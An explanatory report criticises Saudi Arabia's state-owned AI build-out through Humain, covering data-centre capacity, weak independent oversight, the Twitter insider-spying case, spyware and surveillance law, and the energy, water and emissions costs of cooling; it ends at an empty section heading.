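# Criticism of Saudi Arabia's AI build-out: surveillance, human rights and advanced chips

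## What is Saudi Arabia building, and what does the communications ministry do?

Saudi Arabia is building large data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), buying advanced chips for them and developing Arabic language models. Humain handles most of this work. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, set up the company in May 2025. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) promotes the programme at home and abroad.

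The build-out has drawn four main criticisms. More data and better AI could extend the state's surveillance of people in the kingdom. The same tools could help a government that already jails its critics to find and punish more of them. The data centres will need a great deal of electricity, and perhaps water for cooling, in one of the driest countries in the world. An autocratic government would also control some of the most advanced chips on the market.

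A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. AI companies use data centres for compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or, for the largest plans, gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW).

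After the launch, the technology news site Verdict reported that PIF owns all of Humain and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs PIF. Humain manages data centres, buys hardware, sells cloud services, develops models such as the Arabic-language ALLaM, and promotes AI in energy, health care, manufacturing and finance. State capital has paid for most of this so far. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* that PIF now wants its companies to draw less on the state, and that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, aims to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Some of the new money still comes from the state. In November 2026 Humain signed financing deals worth $667 million with Infra, the national infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*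 (2026).

### Announced and operating capacity

In May 2025, the month Humain launched, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that Humain would build up to 500 MW of data centres over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips, beginning with 18,000. Humain also signed agreements with Nvidia's competitors. Fortune (2025) reported a $10 billion agreement with AMD for 500 MW within five years and one with Qualcomm for 200 MW from 2026. By August 2025 Humain had broken ground in Riyadh and Dammam. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported that the company expected both sites to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each.

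At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, Humain and Nvidia expanded their plans to up to 600,000 chips over three years. Part of that total would go to sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, though the number is often cited as a measure of Saudi ambition. The US export licence of the same week covered only tens of thousands of chips. Humain also agreed to build data centres in the kingdom with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, centred on a site of more than 500 MW, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *HUMAIN Expands NVIDIA Partnership for AI Infrastructure*.

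Another large site is at Neom, the state's development zone on the Red Sea coast. Humain and DataVolt, a data centre developer, have started building the first 100 MW of a campus there that could reach 1.5 GW, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Neom's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* says the first 100 MW of a 360 MW project will arrive in 2028, while Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) says the 360 MW will start in phases from the last quarter of 2027. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, would take up to 50 MW of that capacity. It signed a preliminary agreement in October 2026, although the Arab News headline calls it a customer.

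News of a further 84 MW of Nvidia machines came on the same day. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), 14 MW with about 6,000 current-generation chips would come from the end of 2026, followed by 70 MW with about 21,000 next-generation chips in 2027. The second part still depended on final agreements, and Humain did not say whether the 84 MW count towards its earlier targets or are additional to them. An unnamed American customer would take 50 MW, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) first reported. About three-fifths of this compute would therefore be located in Saudi Arabia but used by a foreign company, which matters to any argument about what the Saudi state itself could do with it.

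Much less capacity is running than is planned. At the end of August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that its first systems for Humain were live, with up to 250 MW to follow from 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030. Amin said that Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD chips in 2026, according to Middle East AI News, a regional newsletter. In September, Humain opened a cloud service on Nvidia chips. Middle East AI News reported that, according to Humain, customers were already using more than 90 percent of the cluster, and that the company planned to reach about 35 MW by mid-2027. Humain has also received 1,024 Qualcomm chips of a model that dates from 2019. Tom's Hardware suspected that Humain bought them because newer ones were on back order.

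Leaving aside older and smaller installations, Humain's AI machines probably use some tens of megawatts. The Nvidia cloud presumably draws less than 35 MW, Humain's goal for 2027. If AMD's chips need about as much power as Nvidia's current generation, at 14 MW for 6,000 chips, then 13,000 of them would draw about 30 MW. A total of 65 MW therefore looks like a generous estimate. Humain's target is 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The shortfall against the August 2025 plan for Riyadh and Dammam suggests delay, although a site can have its power supply long before it has all its chips. Hancock notes that Humain told Bloomberg it remained on schedule.

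Official figures for the whole country are much higher because they count every data centre, not only those for AI. Capacity rose from 68 MW in 2021 to 440.3 MW at the end of 2025, above the 400 MW target in the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Annual Report* (2026). It then rose to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. Humain alone would have to build about four times that much by 2030.

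The gap between what is planned and what exists matters more for some of the four criticisms than for others. Worries about electricity, water and the concentration of advanced chips are mostly about what Humain has yet to build. Surveillance and repression do not require gigawatts of computing power, because a government can search messages or match faces with a modest cluster. Saudi ministries have already begun to use Humain's systems. The Ministry of Commerce, one of the first customers of the Nvidia cloud, uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. These are ordinary administrative tasks, but they show that the state already has access to the compute.

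### The ministry, the regulator and the data authority

The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology calls itself the "key supervisor and enabler of the digital sector", and it does both. It offers data centre investors quicker permits and licences, more than 350,000 square metres of land and four technology zones. It also persuades foreign technology companies to move their regional headquarters to the kingdom; 26 had done so by the end of 2025. Its list of the year's successes in local manufacturing includes agreements with Bosch of Germany and Kedacom of China to make security cameras in Saudi Arabia, so the ministry also promotes the manufacture of equipment directly relevant to surveillance.

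The minister, Abdullah Alswaha, does much of the work of attracting AI companies himself. In September 2026 he was in Silicon Valley, offering them compute, capital and access to the Saudi market. The plan he was promoting totals more than 14 GW, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). That is more than twice what Humain intends to have by 2034 and about 30 times the capacity of all Saudi data centres in early 2026.

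The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which licenses telecoms and information technology services, does most of the supervision. Alswaha chairs its board, according to CST's *Our Board Members*, and a representative of his ministry also sits on it. Saudipedia's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission* lists the other members: officials from the ministries of finance, commerce and investment, three people from the private sector, the commission's governor, and a representative of the Presidency of State Security, the kingdom's domestic security agency.

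The governor, Haytham Al-Ohali, was Alswaha's deputy at the ministry from June 2018 until a royal decree moved him to CST in February 2026, according to Saudipedia's *Haytham Al-Ohali*. Before that he ran the Saudi branch of Cisco, the American network company that is now a partner in Humain's joint venture with AMD. Eight years separate the Cisco job from his present one, and officials with industry experience are common in telecoms regulation everywhere, but his career still illustrates how closely the ministry, the regulator and technology companies are connected.

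A separate body, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), makes national policy on data and AI and runs many of the government's data systems. It answers to the prime minister, not to Alswaha. It is also linked to Humain because its researchers first developed ALLaM. Broadly, the ministry and CST look after the networks, the cloud market and the investors, while PIF provides the capital through Humain.

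Alswaha is less closely connected to Humain than to the regulator, CST. Saudipedia's *Abdullah al-Sawahah* (his name has several English spellings) lists him as chair of CST, the Digital Government Authority, the Saudi Space Agency and two research bodies, and as a committee member at Neom, where Humain is building. It lists no role for him at Humain.

The ministry and HUMAIN became formal partners around 1 September 2026, when they signed an agreement on AI infrastructure at Leap, the annual technology fair in Riyadh. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists the agreement's purposes as jointly developing such infrastructure, seeking partnerships and investment, producing specialised studies and solutions, and improving coordination among the organisations involved. None of these tasks in itself obliges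 the ministry to spend money, allot land or grant a licence.

The partnership matters because the minister who signed it chairs the regulator of the market in which Humain, a state-owned company, competes. Amazon is one of Humain's competitors. According to Fast Company Middle East, it plans to open its own Saudi cloud region in December 2026 at a cost of more than $5.3 billion, while also working with Humain on up to 50 MW of capacity.

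### Oversight without independence

The objection to this arrangement is that the promoter, the owner and the regulator all answer to one man, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. He heads the government in which Alswaha serves and to which SDAIA reports, and he chairs PIF, the fund that owns Humain. MEED's *PIF’s 2025 results back 2026-30 strategy shift* (2026) records that PIF's board approved the fund's strategy for 2026 to 2030 under his chairmanship. If Humain misused personal data, or gave the security services access that the law does not allow, any official who acted against it would be acting against a company owned by the crown prince's fund.

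Many countries have state-owned companies and ministers with too many posts, but people outside the government can usually limit the damage by asking questions. Saudi Arabia has very few such people. It has no elected national legislature; the king appoints all the members of the Shura Council, which advises on laws. It also has no free press. Arab News and Asharq Al-Awsat, the source of much of the news about Humain, belong to a Saudi media group with close ties to the government, and they largely report what officials and companies announce.

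The overlap of posts is on the public record, but it does not prove that CST has bent a rule for Humain or ignored an abuse. Critics would need to identify a particular decision and obtain the documents behind it, as parliamentary committees and investigative reporters do in other countries. They therefore have a strong case that safeguards are missing, but a weaker one that there has been wrongdoing.

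Some checks exist. The National Center for Performance Measurement, a separate government body, monitors whether the ministry meets its targets for megawatts and jobs, but not whether it respects people's rights. PIF publishes audited accounts, and an adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a stock market listing would bring audited disclosure at Humain too. Investors, however, mostly want to know about revenue and debt. They might ask who Humain's customers are, but they have less reason to ask what the Ministry of Interior does with the service.

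Saudi officials defend central direction as a source of speed and independence. In his foreword to the annual report, Alswaha credits the kingdom's progress to early regulation, fast construction and staff training, and presents the effort as an attempt to do the work of generations in much less time. A single chain of command does make it easier to line up land, power, permits and capital for projects of this size. Humain, AMD and Cisco also cite AI sovereignty, The National (2026) reports, meaning that a country should be able to run its digital systems with less reliance on others, and that customers should control where their data are stored and how their models work. Critics can accept all of these arguments and still object, because they worry about state control over data, and keeping data on servers in Riyadh makes it easier for the Saudi government to reach, even if it is harder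 for foreign governments to do so.

In 2023, SDAIA also published its AI Ethics Principles for everyone who builds or uses AI in the kingdom. The principles are fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability, and they resemble those of many other governments. They are guidance with no penalties of their own; binding duties come from the kingdom's data and cybercrime laws. They also do not set up an independent body to which people could complain about government systems, and SDAIA, which wrote the principles, operates some of the largest of those systems.

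## Could data and AI systems in the kingdom be used against critics of the state?

The Saudi state has already gone to considerable trouble to identify its anonymous critics. The most detailed evidence comes from a US criminal case involving two Twitter (now X) employees who looked up the private details of Saudi users in 2014 and 2015. The case is relevant to the build-out, although it predates Humain by a decade and involved neither AI nor a data centre in the kingdom. Saudi officials were seeking data that a foreign company held abroad, and if the company had kept it in Riyadh, the officials could have tried to get it by legal order.

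### The Twitter case

Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, joined Twitter's San Francisco office in November 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who was not yet crown prince. They met again in London that December. Binasaker gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000, and they discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. The Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), which reprints the lower courts' rulings, describes what followed.

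About a week after the London meeting, Abouammo began opening the @mujtahidd account in Profile Viewer, an internal Twitter tool. It showed a user's recent activity, email address, phone number and IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Such details can be enough to reveal who runs an anonymous account. He opened @mujtahidd on seven days up to late February 2015. That month he also looked up @HSANATT, a second account critical of the government, which Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official.

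That same month, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name. He sent another $100,000 in July, after Abouammo had left Twitter, and apologized for the delay. He sent a third $100,000 in January 2016.

Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep Twitter running, could see more user data than Abouammo. According to FBI agent Letitia Wu in *Criminal Complaint* (2019), he could see the device and browser a person used and a log of everything that person did on the site. In May 2015 Alzabarah flew to the Washington area for less than 12 hours to meet Binasaker, who was visiting with an official delegation. A week later he started accessing accounts, and by November he had looked at the data of more than 6,000 users. Alzabarah has never stood trial, so no court has tested these allegations.

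According to Wu, Alzabarah opened about 5,500 of the 6,000 accounts on a single day in June, possibly through bulk searches, so Riyadh had probably not picked out most of their owners. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) does not repeat the 6,000 figure. It charges him with opening the accounts of "dozens" of users over the whole period and of "hundreds" while he was on leave in Saudi Arabia. Saudi police had also sent Twitter emergency requests about at least 33 of the 6,000 accounts, and these may be a better guide to the state's interest.

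American law lets a company voluntarily hand over user data if it believes in good faith that someone's life is in danger. Twitter granted at least seven Saudi requests on this basis in 2015, and some may have been justified, since one of the accounts had posted pictures of a homemade bomb. But Alzabarah's searches went well beyond these requests. Binasaker's notes on one user included a login from after Twitter had answered the official request. He also had notes on two users about whom the kingdom had made no request. The kingdom also made no request about @mujtahidd in the months when Alzabarah opened that account on at least nine days.

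Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015. He admitted looking at user data but said he had been curious. The company took his laptop and escorted him out. That evening he, an associate and Binasaker called one another and the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles several times. The next morning Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter, and he resigned by email from the plane. Within a month, Wu wrote, he was working under Binasaker on a team that monitored and manipulated social media for the kingdom's benefit. American prosecutors also charged Ahmed Almutairi, a Saudi marketing executive, as the go-between. Both men were believed to be in Saudi Arabia, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* (2019).

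### Which convictions stand?

Only Abouammo faced a jury. In August 2022 it convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, conspiracy, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record, but acquitted him on five other fraud counts, according to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*. Prosecutors had no direct proof that he passed the data on. He denied doing so, and investigators never recovered his WhatsApp messages to Binasaker. The trial judge, Edward Chen, found the timing of the meetings, searches and payments sufficient evidence, although he called the conspiracy charge "somewhat of a close call".

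Chen sentenced Abouammo in December 2022 to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the watch and the cash bribes he took, according to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. At the sentencing, a woman told the court that the Saudi authorities had detained her brother, an aid worker, over a satirical Twitter account. She said they had kept him in solitary confinement and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks. Her account matches the case of Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, a Red Crescent worker whom a Saudi court sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2021. The case shows what may happen after the state identifies someone, but the appeal ruling does not trace his arrest to Abouammo's searches.

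The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld all of Abouammo's convictions in December 2024. It threw out his sentence because the trial court had used an outdated method to calculate the victims' losses (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case*, 2024). By then Abouammo had left prison. Chen resentenced him to the time he had served and two years of supervision (Collins, *Justices to hear argument on whether a crime's "contemplated effects" can expand*, 2026).

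The Supreme Court has since overturned Abouammo's conviction for forging a document. When FBI agents visited him at home in Seattle in 2018, he went upstairs, forged an invoice for $100,000 of consulting work and emailed it to them. Prosecutors tried him for this in San Francisco, where the agents were based. On 11 June 2026, in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the justices ruled unanimously that the trial belonged in Seattle because the crime was complete once he had forged the document. They considered no other count and returned the case to the Ninth Circuit. His convictions for acting as a Saudi agent, conspiracy, fraud and money laundering still stand. The forgery count had not lengthened his original sentence, because Chen had imposed 42 months on every count, to run at the same time.

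The evidence points to the royal court, and neither the complaint nor the indictment mentions the communications ministry. There is one link to the Interior Ministry. On his day trip, Alzabarah went to a house in Virginia that a ministry employee at the Saudi embassy had leased. The Ninth Circuit concluded that Binasaker was acting for the kingdom and described him as the "right-hand-man" of the prince who now chairs PIF, Humain's owner. It did not rule on whether the prince had ordered the searches.

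Some of the users sought redress from Twitter. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, sued the company for failing to protect his account. He lost in November 2024 because he had filed too late, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024). The court therefore never decided whether Twitter had been negligent.

### What Saudi law allows

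In January 2015 Binasaker sent Abouammo a file accusing @mujtahidd of breaking the kingdom's Anti-Cyber Crime Law by slandering members of the royal family. The 2007 law sets a penalty of up to five years in prison and a fine of 3 million riyals ($800,000) for producing or sending online material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. The accusation gave Binasaker no legal power over Twitter's records in San Francisco, but a Saudi investigator who suspects the same offence can make a formal demand to a company in Riyadh.

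Saudi officials point to the Personal Data Protection Law, which the authorities have fully enforced since September 2024. It generally requires a legal basis for using personal data, limits what organisations may collect and gives people a right to see the data held about them. These rules can protect customers from a careless shop or a bank that sells their records, but they offer much less protection from the state. The law lets public bodies obtain and use data without consent for security reasons, a term broad enough to cover an investigation into a tweet. SDAIA enforces the law, so it would have to oversee its own compliance.

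In a country with independent courts, a company or user could ask a judge to decide whether a security demand was genuine. But the king appoints Saudi judges, and the Specialized Criminal Court, which the government set up in 2008 to try terrorism cases, has also sentenced people for peaceful online posts. A cloud company could still refuse an order, but doing so would put its local staff at risk.

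Salma al-Shehab's case shows how severe the punishment can be. She was a doctoral student at the University of Leeds with a small Twitter following. Police arrested her in January 2021, while she was on holiday in Saudi Arabia, over tweets supporting jailed women's rights activists. A court first sentenced her to six years in prison. In August 2022 an appeal court, applying the counterterrorism and cybercrime laws, raised this to 34 years, to be followed by a 34-year travel ban. Later rulings cut the prison term to 27 years in 2023 and to four years in September 2024, with a further four years suspended. She left prison in February 2025, still under a travel ban. She had posted under her own name, so her case is not evidence of how the state identifies critics.

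With such cases in mind, Human Rights Watch and a group of 18 organisations urged Microsoft in 2023 to halt its plan for a Saudi cloud region until it showed how it would keep the data centres from contributing to abuses. Campaigners made a similar appeal to Amazon in 2024. But Microsoft has finished building its three sites in the Eastern Province and plans to open them in the last quarter of 2026, and Amazon's region is due in December.

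Both companies have signed the Trusted Cloud Principles, a 2021 industry statement that asks governments to approach customers before cloud providers, and to let providers notify customers of demands for data and challenge those demands. These requests are sensible, but they protect customers only if the government grants them and a court hears the challenge. Encryption is a stronger safeguard. If a customer keeps the keys outside the kingdom, the provider can hand over only unreadable files. This works well for stored backups but less well for AI services, which usually have to decrypt data to process them. It doesn't protect people whose data belong to a Saudi ministry or telephone company, because the ministry or company is the customer and holds the keys.

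### Spyware

Officials may not need a cloud company to get a particular person's messages. In January 2026 the High Court in London ordered Saudi Arabia to pay more than £3 million to Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist who lives in Britain. The judge found a compelling basis for concluding that the kingdom or its agents were responsible for infecting his iPhones with Pegasus, which is made by the Israeli company NSO Group and can read messages and switch on the microphone.

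Saudi Arabia argued that state immunity protected it from the claim, but lost that argument in 2022. It did not contest the later stage, so the judge heard no Saudi evidence against the technical findings. The judgment is still stronger evidence than a researcher's report or a newspaper investigation, because a court examined the material and attributed the hacking to a state. Like the Twitter case, this one concerns a few chosen targets, but AI might change how many people the authorities have the resources to watch.

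### What AI could add

Official use of AI is easiest to document in camera systems. SDAIA's Baseer platform analyses video during the hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, to count people and detect dangerous crowding. The safety argument is serious, since a crush near Mecca in 2015 killed at least 769 pilgrims by the official count. Saudi digital identity services also use face recognition to verify people's identities. Critics expect the authorities to combine these abilities, so that a camera network could pick out one face in a crowd or list everyone who attended a gathering. Saudi Arabia bans protests, which gives the police a reason to want such a system. Baseer is not evidence that they use one against dissidents, though much of the equipment would be the same.

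The state's interest in online posts is well documented, but its use of AI to analyse them is not. The team that Alzabarah joined in 2016 was made up of people. A language model that reads Arabic dialects could do far more of the same work, sorting millions of posts by their attitude to the government or comparing an anonymous account's writing style with that of named users. It would make mistakes, especially with irony, and under laws this broad a mistake could start an investigation. Humain's Arabic models would be suited to the task, but so would foreign models that anyone can download. Critics who expect Humain to supply such a service base this on the state's record and the technology's capabilities, not on a known contract.

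Chatbots raise worries about both political bias and surveillance. Humain released its own chatbot, Humain Chat, in August 2025. It runs on the ALLaM model, and the company promotes it as rooted in Islamic and Arab values. Humain argues, fairly, that models trained mainly on English serve Arabic speakers poorly. Critics fear that adjusting the chatbot for local values will also make it avoid political subjects or flatter the state. Anyone can test for this by asking Humain Chat and foreign models the same questions, such as about the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi or the jailing of clerics. The surveillance worry is that people tell chatbots things they would not post, so if a state-owned company keeps those conversations, it has a record of its users' private doubts. This is harder to test from outside.

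In 2026 Humain's partnership with Mistral, the French AI developer, brought these concerns to Europe. Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, so a Saudi agency could run those without an agreement. A partnership could add engineers who know how to adapt the models, along with the reputation of a European company. Critics can reasonably ask Mistral which uses its contract forbids and how it would detect a breach. The partnership alone does not show that anyone has used Mistral's models against Saudi critics.

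### Would the Global AI Hub Law protect a dissident?

Saudi Arabia's main answer to foreign customers who distrust its legal system is the draft Global AI Hub Law, which CST published for consultation in April 2025. It would allow three kinds of "data embassy", a data centre in the kingdom that operates under another country's law. A foreign government could run one for its own use under a treaty with Saudi Arabia, or a private operator could run one under a similar agreement. In the third kind, a Saudi-based provider could host foreign customers' data under the law of a state that the Saudi authorities had approved.

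This could be an improvement on ordinary Saudi hosting for a French hospital or an Estonian ministry, since a court at home would decide who may see the files. A dissident in Jeddah would gain very little, because her phone, bank and government records would remain under Saudi law and the police could still arrest her and search her phone. She would benefit only if she used a foreign service that kept its data in such a hub, and only as long as the Saudi government honoured an agreement to which she was not a party.

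Even with full compliance, insiders could misuse their access to data. Twitter was an American company, and American law governed what its employees did with user data in San Francisco. That law let prosecutors convict Abouammo seven years after his last search, but it did not stop him or Alzabarah from opening the accounts.

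## Can the data centres be powered, cooled and kept safe from attack?

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a data centre has to remove that heat or its chips will slow down and eventually fail. When the air outside is 15°C, fans can do much of the cooling. Saudi summer temperatures often pass 40°C, and the outside air may then be too warm to cool the machines directly. The site then has to run chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use more electricity as the weather gets hotter.

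Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computers use. If the computers draw 100 MW and the whole site draws 130 MW, the PUE is 1.3. Most of the other 30 MW goes to cooling. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) cites average PUEs of 1.41 for data centres worldwide, 1.14 for the largest cloud companies' sites and 1.92 for ordinary corporate sites.

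A data centre can save electricity by evaporating water, which absorbs heat as it turns to vapour. Evaporative cooling uses 1.8 to 3 litres for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) that the computers use, according to Syed and colleagues. It works well in dry Riyadh and less well in the humid summers of Dammam, on the Gulf coast. Air-cooled chillers use almost no water but more electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) doesn't count water, so an operator can improve its PUE by evaporating more.

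Companies often answer criticism of their water use by pointing to closed-loop cooling, in which the same liquid circulates between the chips and the cooling plant through sealed pipes. This saves water only if the plant releases the heat without evaporation, and a sealed loop indoors can still feed a cooling tower outdoors. Liquid cooling helps in a hot country because the liquid can be warmer than the air that fans would need, so chillers can run for fewer hours. Syed and colleagues report that one operator, XDS Datacentres, immerses its servers in liquid in Riyadh and Jeddah and uses no water for cooling.

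### The desalination loop

Saudi Arabia has no permanent rivers and gets much of its drinking water by desalinating seawater, which takes energy. Critics say more computing therefore requires more cooling water, more desalination and more fuel.

Desalinating the cooling water in a modern plant adds little to a data centre's electricity use. Reverse osmosis, which forces seawater through fine membranes, typically takes 3 to 4 kWh per 1,000 litres. Desalinating 3 litres therefore takes about 0.01 kWh, roughly 1 percent of the electricity that the computers use while those 3 litres evaporate. Older plants that boil seawater need several times as much energy, and pumping water from the coast to Riyadh adds more. Most desalination in the region still runs on oil and gas, but the last major investment in plants that boil seawater was in 2018, according to the International Energy Agency's *The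 Future of Electricity in the Middle East and North Africa*.

Chillers that avoid using water can easily add 10 percent to a site's electricity use, so evaporating desalinated water may cause lower emissions. The stronger objection to evaporative cooling is that a large site would compete with homes and farms for desalinated water, and would have to shut down or switch to another cooling system if its supply failed.

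### What would a 500 MW site emit?

A site that draws 500 MW all year, about the size of the one planned with xAI, uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours of electricity. The official Saudi emission factor, set in 2021 and used by KFUPM, a university in Dhahran, in its own emissions inventory, is 0.568 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, generating the site's electricity would emit about 2.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year. If solar power supplied half the electricity, the total would fall to about 1.2 million tonnes.

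Inzonex's online directory, *Power plants in Saudi Arabia*, gives a higher figure for the grid's carbon intensity, 692 grams per kWh in 2024, which it takes from the energy think tank Ember. That figure would raise the site's estimated emissions to 3 million tonnes. Our World in Data's *Lifecycle carbon intensity of electricity generation* (2026) presents Ember's measure as a life-cycle one, so it also covers emissions from activities such as producing fuel and building plants. This may explain much of the difference between the two estimates. On either estimate, the Saudi grid emits more carbon per kWh than the world average, which the IEA puts at 435 grams for 2025.

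The reason is that Saudi Arabia generates almost all its electricity from gas and oil. In 2024 gas supplied 63 percent, oil 34 percent and renewables 2 percent, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Saudi Arabia*. Ember's *Saudi Arabia* (2026) still gives a clean share of 2 percent, but the energy newsletter MEES, using newer company data, reports that solar and wind produced 24.7 TWh in 2025, more than 5 percent of the total. The government wants renewables to reach 50 percent by 2030. It has missed such targets before. In 2023 it fell almost 25 GW short of a goal of 27.3 GW.

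One 500 MW site would not strain the grid much. Saudi Energy, the main electricity company, generated 237.8 TWh in 2025 and says this was over 57 percent of the kingdom's output, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Energy Reports Highest-Ever Operating Revenues of SAR102.2 Billion*. That puts national output at a little over 400 TWh, of which the site would use about 1 percent. But Humain's target for 2030 is 1.9 GW, which would use nearly 17 TWh a year at full power, about two-thirds of what all Saudi solar and wind farms combined produced in 2025.

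### The case for cheap solar

Saudi officials and their supporters treat energy as the kingdom's great advantage. Yasir al-Rumayyan, PIF's governor, cited it in 2024 when he promoted Saudi Arabia as an AI hub outside the United States. The low cost of solar power supports his argument. According to energy ministry figures in Zawya, two plants can produce electricity for 1.04 and 1.09 US cents per kWh, the lowest costs in the world. The ministry had connected 12.3 GW of renewables by the end of 2025.

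In *A Commentary on the 2025 IEA Future of Electricity*, Elshurafa (2025) argues that outsiders underestimate how quickly the kingdom is changing. He works at KAPSARC, a Riyadh think tank that advises the Saudi energy sector. The IEA expects Saudi power plants to generate 30 to 40 TWh a year from oil in 2035, while Elshurafa expects almost none. He notes that the country burned 21 percent less crude oil in July 2025 than a year earlier. The IEA also reports that Saudi power plants shifted from oil to gas that year. But Elshurafa describes the 2030 goal as renewables and storage making up nearly half of installed capacity. That is easier to reach than generating half of all electricity from renewables, because solar panels produce nothing at night.

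Data centres also need electricity at night, when solar farms produce none. To supply half of a 500 MW site's yearly electricity, a solar farm would need about 1 GW of panels, if they averaged a quarter of their maximum output. At midday the farm would produce more than the site could use, and after dark the site would rely on gas and oil unless it had batteries. The grid batteries that Saudi Arabia had connected by the end of 2025 could store a total of 8 gigawatt-hours, enough to run one such site for 16 hours.

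If the state would have built the solar farm anyway to replace oil, assigning its output to Humain makes the data centre look cleaner without lowering the country's emissions. Humain could address this criticism by paying for solar farms and batteries beyond the existing programme and publishing hourly figures for its electricity use.

### What the UAE model found

Syed and colleagues modelled the environmental impact of state-backed AI in the UAE, Bangladesh, India and Kenya, but not in Saudi Arabia. Their best-known figures are for a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in the UAE, whose computers would draw 1.31 MW all year. They multiplied the yearly electricity use by 3 litres per kWh to get 34.3 million litres of water. They also estimated emissions of 9,624 tonnes of CO2, assuming a PUE of 1.8 and the average carbon intensity of the UAE grid.

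Both figures use the top of a range. Water use falls to 20.6 million litres with the lowest value for evaporation, and emissions fall to about 6,400 tonnes with a PUE of 1.2, which the paper considers typical of large new sites. The two figures are also hard to reconcile, because a site that evaporated so much water should not need a PUE as high as 1.8. Immersion cooling would cut water use to 0.57 million litres. The paper describes its results as order-of-magnitude estimates for comparing countries and relies on national or regional averages instead of measurements at real sites.

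The paper compares the 34.3 million litres to the needs of 940 people, which allows each person about 100 litres a day. But it also gives water use in the UAE as more than 500 litres per person a day, and at that rate the cluster would use as much water as fewer than 190 residents.

But the cluster is tiny by Humain's standards. At the same rates of evaporation, a 500 MW site with a PUE of 1.2 would need 6.6 to 11 billion litres of water a year. The higher figure is about what 60,000 people use at the UAE's rate per person. The 1,024-chip cluster would emit more carbon in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE, about 11,700 tonnes at the official Saudi emission factor. The UAE gets almost a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, while Saudi Arabia has no nuclear plants.

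### Why heat matters little to the owner

For investors, desert heat is a minor expense. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, models the finances of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. It estimates that cooling such a site costs $60 million more over its life in a hot climate than in a cool country like Finland. By comparison, a year's delay would cost an American site about $550 million, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion.

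Delay is expensive because a new site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month. IT equipment, mostly chips, makes up about 80 percent of the initial investment and costs much the same everywhere, while electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue under the model's main assumptions. If these figures roughly hold for Saudi Arabia, a year's delay at Riyadh or Dammam would cost Humain far more than the climate would over the site's lifetime.

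Extra cooling causes the same emissions however little the electricity costs. Suppose heat raises the PUE by 0.1 at a site whose computers draw 100 MW. The extra 10 MW would cause about 50,000 tonnes of CO2 a year at the official Saudi emission factor. At 5 cents per kWh, the electricity would cost $4.4 million a year, less than the site could earn in a day. The owner therefore has little financial reason to avoid those emissions. It does not pay for the harm they do elsewhere, and Saudi Arabia's carbon-credit scheme is voluntary.

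Cheap fuel weakens the incentive further. Climate Action Tracker reports that Saudi Arabia had the highest fossil fuel subsidies per person in the G20 in 2022. Elshurafa argues that the common method of measuring subsidies, by the gap between domestic and international prices, exaggerates them in countries that export oil. Even if he is right, the price of electricity does not include the damage from CO2.

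### The strikes on Amazon

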